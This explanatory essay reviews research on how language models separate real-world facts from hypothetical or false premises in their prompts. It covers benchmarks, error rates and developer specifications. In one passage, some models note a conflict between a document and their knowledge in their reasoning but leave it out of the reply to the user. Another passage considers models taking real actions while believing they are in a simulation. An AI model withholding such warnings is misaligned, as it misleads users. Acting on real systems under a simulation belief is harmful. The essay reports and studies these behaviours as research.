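# Whether language models keep real-world truth apart from truth in a hypothetical scenario

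## What it means for a statement to be true, true in a scenario, or plausible

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers written messages in writing. It is built on a language model, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next and then trained further to hold a conversation. People ask chat models about the real world, such as what a drug does or who runs a country, and about made-up worlds, such as the plot of a novel or a thought experiment that starts with "suppose". The same question can have different right answers in the real world and in a made-up one. The wording usually makes clear which world the user means, but problems can arise when a prompt contains both a made-up text and a question about the real world.

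### The capital of France is Lyon

Suppose a company puts a chat model on its website and gives it one standing instruction: "The capital of France is Lyon." The instruction doesn't mention a game or story. Five statements about France can then be classified as follows.

| Statement | True in the real world? | True in the scenario? | Consistent with the scenario? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
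| The capital of France is Paris | Yes | No | No | Very |
| Lyon is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very |
| The president of France lives in Lyon | No | Probably | Yes | Not very |
| Lyon stands on the river Loire | No | No | Yes | Fairly |
| France moved its capital to Lyon in 1950 | No | Unsettled | Yes | Hardly |

A statement is true in the real world if it holds there at the time of asking, whatever the company writes in its instruction. For example, the French president's official residence is the Élysée Palace, which is in Paris.

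A scenario is a situation set out by a prompt, story or document, whether or not it is real. A statement is true in the scenario if it holds in that situation, including whatever carries over from the real world. Lyon is in France in the scenario because it is in France in the real world and nothing in the instruction implies otherwise.

Consistency with a scenario is a much weaker condition than truth in it. A statement is consistent if nothing in the prompt rules it out, regardless of real-world facts. A single sentence giving France a new capital rules out Paris as the capital, as long as a country has only one, but it doesn't rule out any claim about rivers. "Lyon stands on the river Loire" is therefore consistent with the scenario. It is still false in the scenario, because the real rivers carry over and the real Lyon stands where the Rhône meets the Saône.

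Plausibility is how likely or natural a statement seems given general knowledge, whether or not it is true. The statement "Lyon is on the Loire" is false, but it can seem plausible because the Loire is the longest river in France and runs past Orléans, Tours and Nantes. Plausibility comes in degrees and depends on who is judging, so a resident of Lyon would find the same statement implausible.

People also confuse these questions with whether a document says something and whether a speaker believes it. Suppose the user writes, "My brother thinks the capital is Marseille." The correct answer to "What does my brother think?" is Marseille, whether the rest of the conversation is about the real France or the France described in the instruction, because the question is about what the brother believes.

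### What carries over into a scenario

The column for truth in the scenario is hard to fill in, because a reader has to infer a whole country from a six-word instruction. Philosophers have faced the same difficulty with fiction. David Lewis, an American philosopher known for his work on possible worlds, gave the classic treatment in "Truth in Fiction" (1978). In one of his examples, it is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories that Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo Station, but a reader can only work this out from a map of London, which is not part of the stories.

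Lewis first considers a strict rule, on which a statement is true in a story only if it holds in every possible world where someone tells the story as known fact. The rule is too strict to be of use. Some of those worlds have a differently arranged London, so the sentence about Paddington would not count as true. His repair is to rank the worlds by how much they differ from ours. In slightly simplified form:

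A statement P is true in a scenario S if some world where S and P both hold is more like the actual world than any world where S holds and P does not.

The scenario should differ from the real world only where its premise requires. Lyon therefore stays in France, and the rivers stay where they are. Neither the statement that the capital moved in 1950 nor its denial is true in the scenario, because worlds where the capital moved in some other year, or where Paris was never the capital, seem at least as close to ours as worlds where it moved in 1950.

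Whether the president would live in Lyon if it were the capital of France is a borderline case. Most readers will assume that the president's residence would move with the capital. But Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands while the government sits in The Hague, so one could argue that the smallest change to the real world that makes Lyon the capital would leave the president in Paris. The best available answer is "probably", and a careful test of chat models would leave such an item out.

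Lewis also offers a second version, in which the background comes from what people in the author's community commonly believed. The two versions give different answers about "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", where Holmes concludes that a viper climbed a bell rope to reach its victim. A herpetologist later objected that this species cannot climb a rope, so Holmes may have got the case wrong if the background is zoological fact, but he got it right if the background is Victorian belief. For most questions to a chat model, the version with real facts is the better guide, since a user who stipulates one change presumably wants the rest of the world as it is. A user writing a novel set in 1400 may well want the version based on common belief.

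Grammar marks a related difference between subjunctive and indicative conditionals. "If the capital of France were Lyon, the maps would show Lyon as the capital" is subjunctive. The speaker assumes the real capital is elsewhere and considers what else would be different if it were Lyon. In the indicative "If the capital of France is Lyon, my map is wrong", the speaker allows that Lyon may actually be the capital and draws a conclusion about the actual world. Both sentences are sensible, even though the maps are right in the first and at least one map is wrong in the second. Lewis's rule for scenarios follows the subjunctive pattern.

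The company's instruction is in neither form. A reader can take "The capital of France is Lyon" as a supposition or as news.

### What the model has to go on

Context is all the text the model is given when it answers: the instructions, the conversation so far, and any added documents or search results. The system prompt is the part that comes before the conversation, usually from the developer or the company that deploys the model. The Lyon instruction is a system prompt. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, distinguishes "system" messages, which come from OpenAI, from "developer" messages, which come from whoever builds the application (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI notes that users may be unaware of both.

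Parametric knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France, is what a model has stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The training cutoff is the point after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. If the French parliament moved the capital to Lyon a month after the cutoff, an instruction stating that Lyon is the capital would be correct, and the model's stored answer would be out of date. From its stored knowledge alone, the model may be unable to tell such news from fiction.

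A knowledge conflict is a case in which the context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, built a dataset of these conflicts called Fakepedia. They wrote each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as "Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris", and kept the triplets for which an older language model, GPT2-XL, ranked the true object as the most likely next word. They then swapped in false objects to make 21,308 false triplets and used a language model to write paragraphs that imply them. One paragraph places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In a harder version of the dataset, reaching the false conclusion takes two steps of reasoning.

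Monea and colleagues call an answer "factual" if it is the object of the true triplet, and "grounded" if it fits the information in the context. They made every paragraph false because, if a text about Paris were correct, the answer "Paris" could come from the text or from the model's training, and the answer alone wouldn't show which.

The experiment was motivated by retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the context so that fresh text can correct outdated memory. For that purpose, "Rome" is the desired answer and "Paris" is a failure. For a tourist trying to find the tower, the reverse is true. The experiment used two prompts, one of which told the model to rely on the context alone. Under that prompt, "Paris" is a mistake. Under the other, it seems defensible, though the scoring still counts it as a failure. Whether an answer based on the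 context is correct depends on the question, so when a benchmark's question is vague, the correct answer has to be stipulated.

### Two directions of error

Scenario intrusion is the error of answering a real-world question with what the scenario or document says. For example, a student on the company's website types, "I have a geography test tomorrow. What is the capital of France in real life?" and the model replies "Lyon", which is the capital in the scenario.

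Knowledge intrusion is the opposite error, in which the model answers a question about a scenario or document with real-world knowledge. For example, a model told that Lyon is the capital of France may answer "Paris" when a user asks which city is the capital in that scenario. The error can also appear late in a response. A model asked for a short story set in the same scenario may treat Lyon as the capital in the first paragraph but mention "Paris, the French capital" in the fourth.

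A model can't avoid both errors by always relying on the same source. If it always follows its context, it commits scenario intrusion whenever the context is false and the question is about the real world. If it always follows its parametric knowledge, it gets questions about a scenario wrong whenever the scenario departs from the facts. This makes simple averages misleading. On a test made up of knowledge conflicts, with each item given once with a real-world instruction and once with a scenario instruction, either model scores 50 percent without distinguishing between the two instructions.

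Pair accuracy fixes this. It is the share of items that a model answers correctly under both instructions. For N items, let r be 1 if the model gets the real-world question right and 0 otherwise, and let s be the same for the scenario question. Then

pair accuracy = (r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + … + r_N s_N) / N.

Both fixed habits score zero on pair accuracy. The two separate scores don't determine pair accuracy on their own. If a model gets a share a of the real-world questions right and a share b of the scenario questions, its pair accuracy can be anywhere from a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of a and b. With 90 percent on each, the range is 80 to 90 percent. With 60 percent on each, it is 20 to 60 percent, so two models with the same two scores can differ threefold in how often they get both questions in a pair right.

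### What developers say a model should do

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, comes closest to addressing the problem directly. It describes the values and behavior the company wants, and it distinguishes sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true, from performative assertions, which both speakers know are not direct expressions of the speaker's own views. Honesty norms apply only to sincere assertions, so Claude does not lie when it writes a persuasive essay on request, plays a role, or complies with a user's request to lie.

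Askell and colleagues add a case that doesn't involve role-play. If someone asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain the meaning, because the context makes clear that the answer is given within the practice of tarot. The user can still ask directly whether tarot predicts anything, which is a question about the real world.

Under the definition, both speakers must know that a statement is a performance. The student on the company's website cannot see the instruction about Lyon, so if the model names Lyon as the capital of France, the student will take that false claim as sincere. The constitution lets operators, the businesses that build on Claude, give the model a persona with another name or keep it to certain topics, but they may not have it give users false information that could deceive them. The right reply is therefore "Paris", even though the operator outranks the student in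 most other matters. "Lyon" becomes a proper answer if the website announces an alternate-history game or if the student typed the stipulation.

The constitution also counts it as a fault if Claude refuses to engage with clearly hypothetical scenarios, so a model that corrected the premise every time a user said "suppose" would be breaking the rules.

Under the constitution, Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. This standard differs from real-world truth because a model whose stored facts are out of date can meet it and still be wrong. Claude should also be calibrated, which includes admitting uncertainty, and this partly addresses the problem.

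OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a reorganization around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. This value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An earlier version put it more bluntly as "Do not lie". That rule covered intentionally untrue statements and the deliberate withholding of information that would change the user's understanding, as The A.V. Club reported in *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral in "morally wrong or offensive" situations*. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The Lyon sentence is such a premise if a user offers it in earnest.

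In the October 2025 version of the Spec, some defaults are "guidelines", which context can override without explicit instruction. For example, a user who asks the model to role-play a realistic pirate has waived the guideline against swearing. This rule covers how the model speaks, and leaves open whether what the pirate says about geography has to be true.

The Model Spec also has a chain of command, which ranks instructions by source. The Spec's own root rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the developer, the user, and finally guidelines. Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority by default. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. The hierarchy only partly helps with the Lyon case, because it ranks instructions and "The capital of France is Lyon" is phrased as a statement.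 A retrieved document may have no authority and still be correct about the capital. When the sentence comes from the developer, the model has to decide whether it is an instruction to play along or a mistake. Under the 2025 text, an instruction does not apply if the model suspects it is mistaken.

The current Spec gives a firmer default for actions. GPT should treat their side effects as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like part of a simulation or a test. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, and I see no clear reason why it shouldn't. A model that deletes real files while believing it is in a simulation makes a mistake much like scenario intrusion, with worse consequences than a wrong answer in a geography test.

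These documents describe intended behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", a line that the German site KIberblick includes in its report on the new version, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Askell and colleagues acknowledge the same about Claude.

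## Answering inside a scenario the model knows to be false

Suppose a user asks a chat model what families would feed their cats if cats were vegetarians. The user knows that cats eat meat and isn't looking for a correction. To answer well, the model has to treat the premise as true, set aside any facts that contradict it, and keep the rest of its knowledge.

Each of these steps can fail on its own. A model that doesn't accept the premise answers "fish", or explains that cats are carnivores. A model that accepts the premise but suspends too little of its real-world knowledge may say that families would feed their cats cabbage, and then suggest some tuna as a treat. A model that suspends too much may say that families would feed their dogs cabbage as well, or that nobody can know what such cats would eat, even though the premise doesn't change the facts about cabbage and fish.

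It isn't always clear which real-world facts a false premise suspends. Suppose cats were vegetarian. Cats catch mice partly to eat them, but well-fed house cats hunt too, so a vegetarian cat might still bring home a mouse. Under Lewis's rule, which is to change the actual world as little as the premise allows, cats would arguably still hunt.

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) uses the term "contextual override" for letting the premise replace a stored fact, and "selective retrieval" for drawing on the stored facts that still apply. A model must also be able to leave the scenario. If the user next asks what people really feed their cats, the model should return to the real-world answer, fish.

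### Cabbages in the scenario, fish in reality

The cat example comes from *Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023), which tested five language models in 2022. Because these models complete text rather than hold a conversation, the test compared the probabilities each model assigned to two endings of the same passage. Li and colleagues took 128 items from a psycholinguistic study of human readers and generated another 10,720 from the same pattern. The table shows the percentage of generated items on which each model assigned the higher probability to the "cabbages" type of ending.

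| Passage | Right ending | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa | MPNet | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families would feed cats with … | fish | 31.5 | 35.2 | 47.2 | 36.6 | 14.7 |
| Because cats are carnivores, … Families would feed cats with … | fish | 29.5 | 14.3 | 26.5 | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| If cats were vegetarians, … Families would feed cats with … | cabbages | 53.7 | 34.2 | 61.4 | 66.9 | 71.3 |
| If cats were vegetarians, … In reality, families feed cats with … | fish | 51.9 | 39.4 | 57.3 | 58.1 | 28.0 |

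In every model, the vegetarian premise made "cabbages" more likely than the carnivore premise did, so all of them could override world knowledge to some extent. But a model could get this result without understanding the premise, if the word "vegetarians" simply makes "cabbages" more likely nearby. The last row tests this with the phrase "in reality", which should make "fish" the preferred ending again. Only GPT-3 responded strongly to it. The other four still preferred "cabbages" about as often as before, which is a small example of scenario intrusion. Even GPT-3 did much worse on the original psycholinguistic items, where its preference for the scenario's ending fell only from 68.8 to 56.2 percent.

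Li and colleagues also tested whether models can work out the real state of the world from grammar alone. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that the pets aren't vegetarians, and a model can't get this from stored facts because "the pets" could be any pets. A passage that starts this way and continues "In fact, people feed the pets with" should therefore end in "fish". If it starts with "Because the pets are vegetarians", it should end in "cabbages". On the generated items, GPT-3 chose fish 47.6 percent of the time after the "if" sentence and 32.2 percent after the "because" sentence, so the grammar had some effect. But it chose fish 73.8 percent of the time with no opening sentence. The "if" sentence made fish less likely even though it implies that the pets eat meat, presumably because it contains the word "vegetarians".

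Li and colleagues found that the more strongly a model preferred the true ending without a premise, the better it did when given a counterfactual premise. They suggest that facts that are common in training text are also common in "what if" passages. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) reports a conflicting pattern across languages. In English, French, Swahili and Turkish, models recalled facts well but made more errors when the context was false. In one example, the prompt placed George Washington in India, but the model's answer placed him in the United States.

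The wording may explain the difference, since Li's passages introduce the premise with "if" and the prompt about Washington labels it "Fact". A model has more reason to resist a false statement offered as fact, although in that test the model was told to answer from the fact given.

### When "might have" becomes "did"

A model can also fail by accepting a hypothetical too readily. In *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) tested GPT-4, Llama 2, Mixtral and two versions of GPT-3.5. They gave each model a one-sentence text and a question, and told it to answer with words from the text or return "None" if the text had no answer.

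To separate reading from memory, Basmov and colleagues began with 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer correctly without a text. They used three sets of 50 items each. The text states the true answer in the supported set and a false one in the contradicting set. In the imaginary set, invented names replace the real ones, so the model has no stored knowledge to help or hinder it. They illustrate the design with bigos, a Polish stew, and "Zorg", an invented name.

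| Form of the text | Supported | Contradicting | Imaginary | Right answer to "What is Bigos?" or "What is Zorg?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | Bigos is a stew | Bigos is a cake | Zorg is a stew | The dish named in the text |
| Negation | Bigos is not a stew | Bigos is not a cake | Zorg is not a stew | None |
| Doubt | It is unlikely that Bigos is a stew | It is unlikely that Bigos is a cake | It is unlikely that Zorg is a stew | None |
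| Modal verb | Bigos could have been a stew | Bigos could have been a cake | Zorg could have been a stew | None |
| Conditional | If Bigos were a stew … | If Bigos were a cake … | If Zorg were a stew … | None |

The conditional came in two versions, with the key statement in either the "if" clause or the "would" clause. The question was always what Zorg is, and "Zorg could have been a stew" doesn't answer it, so the model should abstain. The same text would answer the question "What could Zorg have been?" When checking claims against documents, a model that reads "might have" as "did" will confirm things the document never asserts.

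The models were scored by F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the expected answer. On plain statements, all the models scored near-perfectly on the supported and imaginary sets, but GPT-3.5 scored below 70 percent on the contradicting set, as did GPT-4 under one of its two prompts. Most models also handled negation in the imaginary set, but every model's score on that set fell steeply when the statements used modal verbs and conditionals.

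In 94.64 percent of its errors on imaginary-set questions where it should have abstained, ChatGPT ignored the word or clause that made the text hypothetical or negative. For example, one text says that the Zogloxians, an invented people, would have fought for women's rights if their society had been progressive. When asked what they fought for, ChatGPT answered "Women's rights".

Knowledge intrusion can't explain this, since no model has prior information about the Zogloxians. The model treated a hypothetical as an assertion, so it reported a possible event as one that had happened. This is a form of scenario intrusion confined to a single sentence.

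Basmov and colleagues allowed models to answer only with a phrase from the text or "None", although a sensible reader of a text with "might have" could reply "possibly women's rights". The trends were the same when they let models reply in any form. The restriction is also less of a problem for the conditionals, because "would have fought, if" suggests that the fighting never took place.

### Memory returns with the hypothetical

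Basmov and colleagues also compared the three sets, which shows how knowledge conflicts affect the models. A model that relies only on the text should do equally well whether the text is about bigos or Zorg. On plain statements, Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-4 under its other prompt did almost equally well across the sets, but the differences reappeared when the text was modal or conditional.

Every model did worst on hypothetical texts when the content was true. Given "Bigos could have been a stew", a model should abstain but tends to answer "stew", because the word is in the text and agrees with memory. Most models did best when the content was false. Given "Bigos could have been a cake", they abstained more often, which is correct. But they also tended to abstain on the plain statement "Bigos is a cake", where they should have answered "cake". Abstentions made up 93 percent of the errors on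 plain texts that contradicted memory. The conflict with memory was triggering the abstentions, so many of the correct answers on the hypothetical texts were probably reactions to that conflict and not to the hypothetical wording.

Llama 2 was the exception. It more often gave the stored answer instead of abstaining, and its scores didn't rise on false hypotheticals.

Basmov and colleagues read 2,880 responses to the supported and contradicting texts. Where the model should have abstained, it treated the text as a plain statement in 48.25 percent of the errors. On the contradicting set, it answered from memory in 22 percent of the errors. For example, when a text said that the Deutsche Mark may be the currency of Germany now, one model answered "Euro". That answer is true in the real world, but the task was to report what the text says, as it would be for a model summarising a false document.

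They tentatively explain the models' behavior as follows. If a model judges that the text doesn't answer the question, it looks for an answer in memory and abstains if it finds none. If it judges that the text does, it compares the text's answer with the one in memory, gives the answer when they match, and tends to abstain when they don't. This explanation fits the pattern of errors, but it is based only on the models' outputs and hasn't been confirmed by examining their internals.

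Better prompts helped but did not solve the problem. Telling the models to ignore their world knowledge raised most scores, and asking afterwards whether the text contained evidence for the answer raised most further. Adding "Let's think step by step" helped some models and harmed others. Under every prompt, hypothetical texts remained harder than plain ones and more vulnerable to interference from memory. Prompts that draw attention to the conflict with world knowledge also help with logic. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) halved a 14-point gap in judging arguments with unbelievable conclusions by first asking the model whether the conclusion was factually believable.

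### If Paris were in Italy

In the tests with bigos and Zorg, a model could in principle answer correctly while ignoring everything it had stored. That strategy fails on a question such as "If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in?" The premise doesn't mention the tower, so the model has to recall that the tower is in Paris and combine that fact with the premise to answer "Italy". Researchers call this a multi-hop question because answering it requires a chain of facts.

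Yamin and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning with yes-or-no questions about causes, on which guessing would score 50 percent. Each prompt told the model to assume that one event causes another, and then asked about a further effect. The assumption could repeat what the model already knew, add to it, contradict it, or be irrelevant to the question. They tested GPT-4o with and without step-by-step prompting, and GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode, which reasons at length before answering. They also finetuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 160 counterfactual examples with worked explanations.

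| The assumption | Example | Accuracy without finetuning | GPT-4o after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats stored knowledge | Rain causes flooding. Does rain damage infrastructure? | 90 to 100% | 90 to 100% |
| Adds something new | Rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does rain improve Timmy's health? | 60 to 75% | About 90% |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Rain makes deserts expand. Does rain help cacti grow? | Near 50% | Slightly higher |
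| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does rain cause flooding? | High, near 100% for GPT-5 | Higher than before |

When the assumption contradicted stored knowledge, the models sometimes answered from memory and sometimes from the prompt, and even GPT-5 did little better than guessing. Some of the poor performance may be because the right answer isn't always obvious. For example, if rain makes deserts expand, cacti have more room to grow, but too much water still rots their roots, so a careful reader could defend "no". The result is good evidence that models handle contradictory premises inconsistently, but weaker evidence that they can't reason from them.

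Finetuning largely fixed GPT-4o's errors on questions with new information but helped little on those with contradictory information. It made Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, worse at ignoring irrelevant assumptions.

### What finetuning teaches instead

Training that rewards factual accuracy may make commercial models less likely to adopt a false premise. To remove that influence, Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, from scratch on an invented set of facts. Each fact linked two entities by a relation. They first trained the networks to chain two facts together, then finetuned them on equal numbers of three kinds of counterfactual questions. Rough real-world analogies for the three kinds follow.

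- If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? The premise changes the first fact in the chain, and the model needs memory for the language.
- If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? The premise changes the second fact, and the model needs memory to connect the tower with Paris.
- If New York were in Canada, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? The premise is irrelevant and the answer is still France.

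The networks quickly learned to repeat the entity named in the premise. This shortcut gives the correct answer to the second question, "Italy", but it also gives "Spain" when the answer should be a language and wrongly places the Eiffel Tower in Canada. The networks did not learn when to ignore the premise. Their accuracy on examples with irrelevant premises never became high, although these made up a third of the finetuning examples.

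When Yamin and colleagues finetuned the same kind of network to write out its intermediate steps, with no false premise involved, it reached 100 percent accuracy, so finetuning itself did not cause the failure. When they mixed the counterfactual questions into the original training, accuracy approached 100 percent even on the worst of the three kinds, and did so faster when a special marker labelled the counterfactual examples. They caution that such mixing can harm performance on factual tasks.

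This suggests that the difficulty lies in how models learn, since the same networks can do the task after different training. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, reached a compatible result with numbers. They define counterfactual prediction by a standard procedure from the theory of causation. Suppose a result y depends on a quantity x through

y = βx + u,

where β is the size of the effect and u stands for everything else about the particular case. The network first infers u from what actually happened, then changes x to a new value x′, and finally predicts the new result with the same u:

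y′ = βx′ + (y − βx).

For example, suppose each hour of study adds 5 points and a student who studied for 2 hours scored 63. The rest of her score, u, is 63 − 10 = 53. If she had studied for 4 hours, she would have scored 53 + 20 = 73. Using the same u in both cases keeps the rest of the world as it is. A model that didn't infer u from her actual score would predict the score of an average student who studied for 4 hours instead of hers.

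Miller and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on many such problems. Each prompt included other examples from which the model could estimate β. With enough examples, its error was close to the lowest possible. A version without attention, which lets a transformer carry information from one part of a text to another, didn't learn the task. The experiment shows that a transformer can carry the unchanged facts of a case into a hypothetical one. It doesn't test whether the network can set aside a conflicting belief, because the prompt contained all the information needed about the case.

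*Better Think Thrice* (2026) treats understanding a changed premise and working out its consequence as separate abilities. It attributes models' difficulty with counterfactual questions to training data that mostly cover the factual case. For example, text that answers "Is 6 divisible by 2?" after redefining division is presumably much rarer than text that answers it under the usual definition.

### What the 2026 tests found

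Newer models seldom give the real-world answer after reading a document altered to contradict it. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, prepared 12 questions for each, and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, without changing the reasoning each answer required. They tested nine models, most of them trained to reason before answering. When a model got a reasoning question wrong on an invented document, its answer matched the one for the real article in only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of cases.

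That rate probably understates how common knowledge intrusion is. An invented version of the article on the Apollo program no longer mentions Apollo, so little in it would prompt a model to recall the real answer.

All nine models were less accurate on the invented documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of them, fell from 95.67 to 92.30 percent, so its error rate rose by a factor of 1.78. Imaginary items may therefore not be a fully neutral test of reading. The models in the 2024 study read one-sentence texts about Zorg almost perfectly, but familiarity seems to help with longer documents and harder questions.

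Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only some of the names and numbers, so real entities appeared alongside invented facts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy fell as the share of replacements rose toward half, then partly recovered as the documents became entirely fictitious. A half-altered document requires the model to override some of what it knows about a subject while other familiar facts still hold, much like the question about Paris and the Eiffel Tower.

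More reasoning didn't remove the gap. GPT-OSS-20B scored 3.10 points lower on invented documents at its low reasoning setting, 4.35 points lower at medium and 4.36 at high. These gaps didn't differ significantly from one another in statistical tests.

Multi-hop questions, which take several steps to answer, remain difficult when the text contradicts what a model learned in training. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) started from questions such as who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. They kept the question, invented a new answer for every step, and rewrote the supporting paragraphs to match. They told the models to use only the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exactly the expected answer to 59.08 percent of questions with the original paragraphs and 50.86 percent with the rewritten ones. Adding paragraphs that supported wrong lines of reasoning reduced this to 47.74 percent.

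Scores on the full test also fell as the chain grew longer. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 34.80 percent on two-step questions and 20.49 percent on four-step questions. The false premises alone can't explain this decline, because longer chains are also harder in true texts and, in this test, come with more false trails.

Open-ended questions give the model a clear premise and leave it to work out nearly everything that follows. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) put 220 such questions to six models, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded whether each answer supported its causal links and met a set of requirements written for the question, including staying faithful to the premise. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. These scores measure the quality of the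 explanations rather than the share of questions answered correctly. The grader comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, though its grades agreed fairly well with those of human judges.

Among answers scoring below 60, 14.5 percent of GPT-5.5's drifted away from the premise, compared with 30.3 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's and 38.8 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Missing or unsupported causal links were more common for every model, affecting between 49.3 and 70.3 percent of these answers. The models' poor answers therefore more often failed to work out what follows from the premise than failed to stick to it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) applies a stricter version of the same idea to science, replacing the changed history with invented physical laws, so that a model fails to stay in the scenario if it forces the real laws onto the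 invented phenomena.

None of these tests repeats the Zorg experiment, in which a hypothetical text comes with a plain question and the right response is to abstain. Some indirect evidence suggests that models would still struggle with it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often fail to abstain from unanswerable questions, even when their internal activity indicates that a question has no answer. No one has yet tested whether these models still read "might have been a stew" as "is a stew".

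## Answering about the real world when the prompt contains a false text

If the student on the company's website asks for the capital of France "in real life" and the model answers "Lyon", it commits scenario intrusion. Most experiments on this error use a false document rather than a story or a stipulation, and most tell the model to use its own knowledge rather than to answer about the real world. Both instructions require the same answer when the model's knowledge is correct, so these experiments are still a fair guide to the student's case, though the required answers can differ when that knowledge is out of date.

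### When the prompt gives no guidance

If a prompt contains a false text and a plain question, models usually answer from the text. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models questions that each model had answered correctly without any text. When a false text was added, the models chose the answer it supported 75 percent of the time. When the text was accurate but didn't apply to the question, such as a page on German speed limits for a question about French ones, the models took a wrong answer from it 29 percent of the time. The rate was 16 to 26 percent for five of the models and 73 percent for OLMo-2-13B, a small open model. These errors seem to occur partly because models treat any text in the prompt as relevant to the question.

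Newer models have the same weakness with professional material. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models on exam questions in health, psychology and economics that all five could answer reliably. They had a language model write an encyclopedia-style article supporting a wrong option, then asked the questions again with the article in the prompt. The models mostly switched to the wrong option. Across this test and two older ones, only about a third of the answers mentioned that the text conflicted with the model's stored knowledge.

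The models that did mention the conflict usually kept their own answer. However, Gemini and the two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their reply to the user. Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from a false document. Nearly all responses flagged the least plausible documents, but only about a quarter flagged the most plausible ones. Users most need warnings about plausible errors, because they are least likely to notice those on their own.

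Larger models are somewhat harder to mislead with cruder falsehoods. Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024), in *Too Big to Fool*, added a line such as "hint: the correct answer is A" to multiple-choice questions where A was wrong. In each of four model families, the larger model lost a smaller share of its accuracy than the smaller one. The larger models still made good use of true hints, so they weren't just ignoring the prompt. Outside the Gemma family, they were also better at following an instruction to pick a wrong answer.

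### One false sentence, two instructions

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) kept the question and the false text fixed and changed only the instruction. The questions were mostly about films, books and the people who made them. One question was who directed the film *Supercock*. The correct answer is Gus Trikonis, but the prompt included a one-sentence "document" naming David Nutter. Five models answered 100 such questions under each of two instructions.

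The first instruction told the model to answer "Based ONLY on the following document" and added "Do not use any prior knowledge." The second told it to answer "based on your own knowledge", said the document "may contain errors", and added "Use your own knowledge, not the document." Under the first instruction, nearly every answer matched the false sentence. These answers were correct because the question was about the document. The table shows the results under the second instruction.

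| Model | Followed the false sentence (reported rate) | Followed it (of 100) | Kept its own answer (of 100) | Gave neither (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% | 63 | 26 | 11 |

The first column gives the study's headline rates. The counts in the other columns are reconstructed, because the study reports two sets of figures that don't match. When Jeripity Venkata splits the same results by how famous the subject of the question is, the rates average 5, 5, 6, 41 and 63 percent. The two sets agree if the headline rates leave out answers that matched neither the false sentence nor the model's own answer. Leaving those out gives 5 out of 82, or 6.1 percent, for GPT-5.5 and 6 out of 51, or 11.8 percent, for Gemini.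 The figures for the other three models match equally well.

Gemini's headline rate is almost twice GPT-5.5's, but it followed the false sentence only once more in 100 questions. The gap depends on the choice of denominator, because about half of Gemini's answers were scored as neither correct nor following the false sentence. Some of these may be refusals or hedges. Others may be correct answers that the scoring program missed, since it only matched words of at least six letters and could overlook a short surname.

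A model that keeps its own answer can also be wrong. On the study's full set of 450 questions, with no document, GPT-5.5 answered 62 percent correctly, Claude 52, Llama 49, Gemini 46 and DeepSeek 40. A model that doesn't know who directed *Supercock* has little knowledge of its own to use instead of the false sentence. The rates therefore measure whether a model used the source it was told to use, and are a weaker measure of how often its answers were true.

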